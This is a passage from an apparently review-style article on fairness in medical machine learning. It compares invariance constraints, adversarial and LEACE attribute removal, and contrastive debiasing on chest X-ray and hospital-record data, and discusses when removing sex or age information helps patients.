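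Much of the accuracy lost on the Dutch data was unnecessary for parity. With the original base rates, which differ by about 30 points, parity requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least about 30 points, but under marginal invariance they added up to 70. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores of men and women, they got the same parity gap with an AUC of 81% instead of 71%. About half of the loss therefore came from hiding sex in the whole representation rather than in the score alone. Aligning only the scores still left an equalized-odds gap of 26 points.

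The effect on equalized odds also depends on the decision threshold. The figures in the table use the threshold that maximises the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. At a threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data. On Adult it narrowed the gap from 39 points to 6, because the model made few positive predictions for anyone.

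The evidence for class-conditional invariance is less reliable than the main table suggests. The paper's appendix lists results for each run, and these match the main table for ordinary training and marginal invariance but not for class-conditional invariance. On Adult, the three runs have equalized-odds gaps of 41, 41 and 48 points, but the main table gives an average of 8. On the Dutch data, the gaps are 6 or 7 points, slightly larger than with ordinary training. The X-ray results do not have this problem.

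### Partial removal on chest X-rays

On the X-rays, marginal invariance narrowed both gaps and barely affected the AUC. The results for different penalty strengths, shown in the table for the edema task, suggest why. The second column gives a probe's AUC for identifying sex.

| | Diagnostic AUC | Probe AUC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.9% | 97.8% | 14.7 | 10.2 |
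| Marginal, weak | 83.5% | 69.3% | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Marginal, medium | 83.5% | 63.1% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Marginal, strong | 83.0% | 62.3% | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Class-conditional, strong | 83.4% | 59.6% | 5.4 | 1.6 |

The equalized-odds gap was smallest at medium strength and grew again at the highest. The pattern was the same for cardiomegaly, where the gap was 9.2 points with ordinary training, 1.0 at medium strength and 5.1 at high strength. The ordinary model probably flagged men more readily than women with the same diagnosis. Reducing this tendency brings the error rates closer together. But full parity requires flagging equal shares of men and women even though more of the men are sick, which tends to make the model flag women more readily than men with the same diagnosis.

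Enforcing invariance made the average predicted risks less accurate, which matters to doctors. For edema, the ordinary model's average predicted risk was within about 1 point of the true rate for both sexes. With strong marginal invariance, it was 6.9 points too high for women and 3.2 points too low for men. Class-conditional invariance reduced these errors only to 5.0 and 2.3 points.

Parikh and colleagues had first tried adversarial training with gradient reversal, but their appendix reports that it failed to hide sex at any of eight strengths. In their tabulated results, a probe still identified sex with an AUC of about 95% on both tasks, but the equalized-odds gaps were only 3.3 points for edema and 3.7 for cardiomegaly, with a diagnostic AUC of 84%. A class-conditional adversary, which should suit equalized odds better, left larger gaps of 7.4 and 7.8 points.

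Adversarial training can remove more than this. A separate exploratory study of edema tested three versions of training against a group of adversaries, with one run per setting. The strongest version lowered the probe's AUC to 52%. Diagnostic AUCs for the three versions were 81 to 83%, compared with 84% for ordinary training.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods did not remove the attribute completely. The adversarial results and the advantage of medium strength both fit this explanation, but neither tests the earlier studies directly. The probe's AUC was also nearly the same for the strength that worked best and the one that was too high (63.1% and 62.3%), so a hospital would have to measure error rates to choose between them.

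Askari and Golnari also narrowed a gap without fully removing the sensitive information. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the embeddings of X-ray models, then trained small neural networks on the edited embeddings. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels sick patients as having no finding. With embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points, and the diagnostic AUC fell by about 2 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points and the AUC by about 1. A neural-network probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's edited embeddings with an AUC of 99.4%.

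The benefits were mostly limited to age. BiomedCLIP's gap between Black and white patients shrank from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the change could have been due to chance. RAD-DINO's gap hardly changed. Askari and Golnari also fitted the erasure on all the records, including the test patients', which a hospital could not do for future patients.

They also tested a different privacy risk: whether an attacker can tell that a particular patient's X-rays were in the training data. Erasing demographic information did not reduce this risk. For one RAD-DINO classifier, the attack's AUC was 90.7% before erasure and 91.3% afterwards. Training a simpler classifier reduced the AUC to 69.4% with no loss of diagnostic performance.

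### Other hospitals and changed populations

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied what happens when a model is used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, two of them adversarial. The sensitive attributes were age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race.

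Several methods worked well within the Boston data. For cardiomegaly, ordinary models' false-negative rates differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best models trained with gradient reversal, or with a method that focuses training on the worst-served group, closed this gap at a similar AUC. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to recognise X-rays with no finding. This correlation doesn't establish that stronger encoding caused the larger gaps, since the models differed in other ways too.

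This study and *MEDFAIR* measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to every older patient's risk score. The ranking of older patients and the AUC for that group stay the same, but more of them cross the threshold for a positive diagnosis. An adversary that removed this addition would narrow the gap in false-negative rates, as Yang and colleagues found, without changing the gap in AUC that Zong and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues also looked at the best trade-offs among many settings, which is a more favourable test than comparing each method's typical performance.

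Even in Boston, models with smaller error-rate gaps on the no-finding task had larger differences in calibration between groups and lower average precision.

Fairness in Boston also did not reliably predict fairness at other hospitals. For detecting effusion (fluid around the lungs), fairness between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with fairness at other hospitals, but for pneumothorax, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and weakly positive in another 3. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. Removing this information may therefore be more useful for models deployed at new hospitals than for models used only where they were trained.

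Parikh and colleagues isolated the effect of changing base rates by training models on groups with equal base rates and then testing them as the rates moved apart. Under marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 2 to 19 points. Under class-conditional invariance, it rose from 1 to 32 points, so an organisation that wanted parity would still have done better with marginal invariance. The equalized-odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed small (5 points at first and 3 at the end), as theory predicts when patients with the same diagnosis look the same as before.

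### Contrastive methods for medical data

None of the large medical studies included a contrastive method. One design for X-rays, from *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024), pretrains the encoder with a contrastive loss. If the anchor is a man with COVID-19, the positives are women with COVID-19 and the negatives are men without it. This combines the positives of BiasCon with the negatives of FSCL. Like both methods, it mixes the groups only within a class.

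In *Debias-CLR*, Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive learning to the hospital records of 1,200 heart-failure patients. To remove information about gender, they identified the half of the features that best predicted it. For each woman, they created a positive example by replacing those features with the average values for men, and they did the reverse for each man. They used all other records as negatives.

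One score measures how differently the embeddings associate men and women with particular heart conditions. It fell from 0.8 to 0.3 for conditions taken from diagnostic codes, and from 0.4 to 0.2 for conditions taken from procedure reports. The paper concludes that predictions of how long patients would stay in hospital did not become less accurate, but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.7% with a random forest classifier, while it rose from 74.3% to 76.5% with logistic regression.

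Agarwal and colleagues did not probe the new embeddings for gender or compare error rates between men and women. Training on these pairs may also remove too much information. Every woman's positive example has the same values for half of the features, so training encourages the encoder to ignore those features entirely, along with any medical differences between women that they record.

### Real differences and misleading ones

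Whether removing sensitive information helps a patient depends on why the groups differ in the training data. At the clinic in the first example, a model that uses sex predicts a 31% chance that a woman with the shadow is sick. If the training data contain equal numbers of men and women, a model that uses only the shadow predicts a 63% chance for everyone who has it.

Suppose the clinic's low rate of disease among women was due to which patients it happened to receive, and half of the women at the next hospital are sick. A woman there with the shadow has an 80% chance of being sick. The model without sex underestimates her risk by 17 points, and the model with sex by 49, so removing information about sex helps. If women really do get the disease less often, her true risk is 31%, and the model without sex estimates about twice that, which could lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. It would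 also underestimate the risk for men with the shadow.

The shadow already satisfies class-conditional invariance, because it is equally common among sick men and sick women. Marginal invariance would require the encoder to distort the evidence by treating some men with a shadow as if they had none, or some women without one as if they had one. Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal. They recommend limiting demographic information to what is needed for accurate prediction, or adjusting thresholds afterwards.

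A third possibility is that doctors at the first clinic overlooked the disease in women, so the recorded rate of 10% is too low. Removing sex from the representation does not correct those labels. Jones and colleagues found little benefit from removal when they mislabelled sick patients in one group.

The data alone rarely show which explanation is right, so Jones and colleagues want medical experts to examine the cause of each difference before anyone removes it. Testing the decision properly would require an unbiased dataset, and a hospital that had one could train on it instead of removing the difference.
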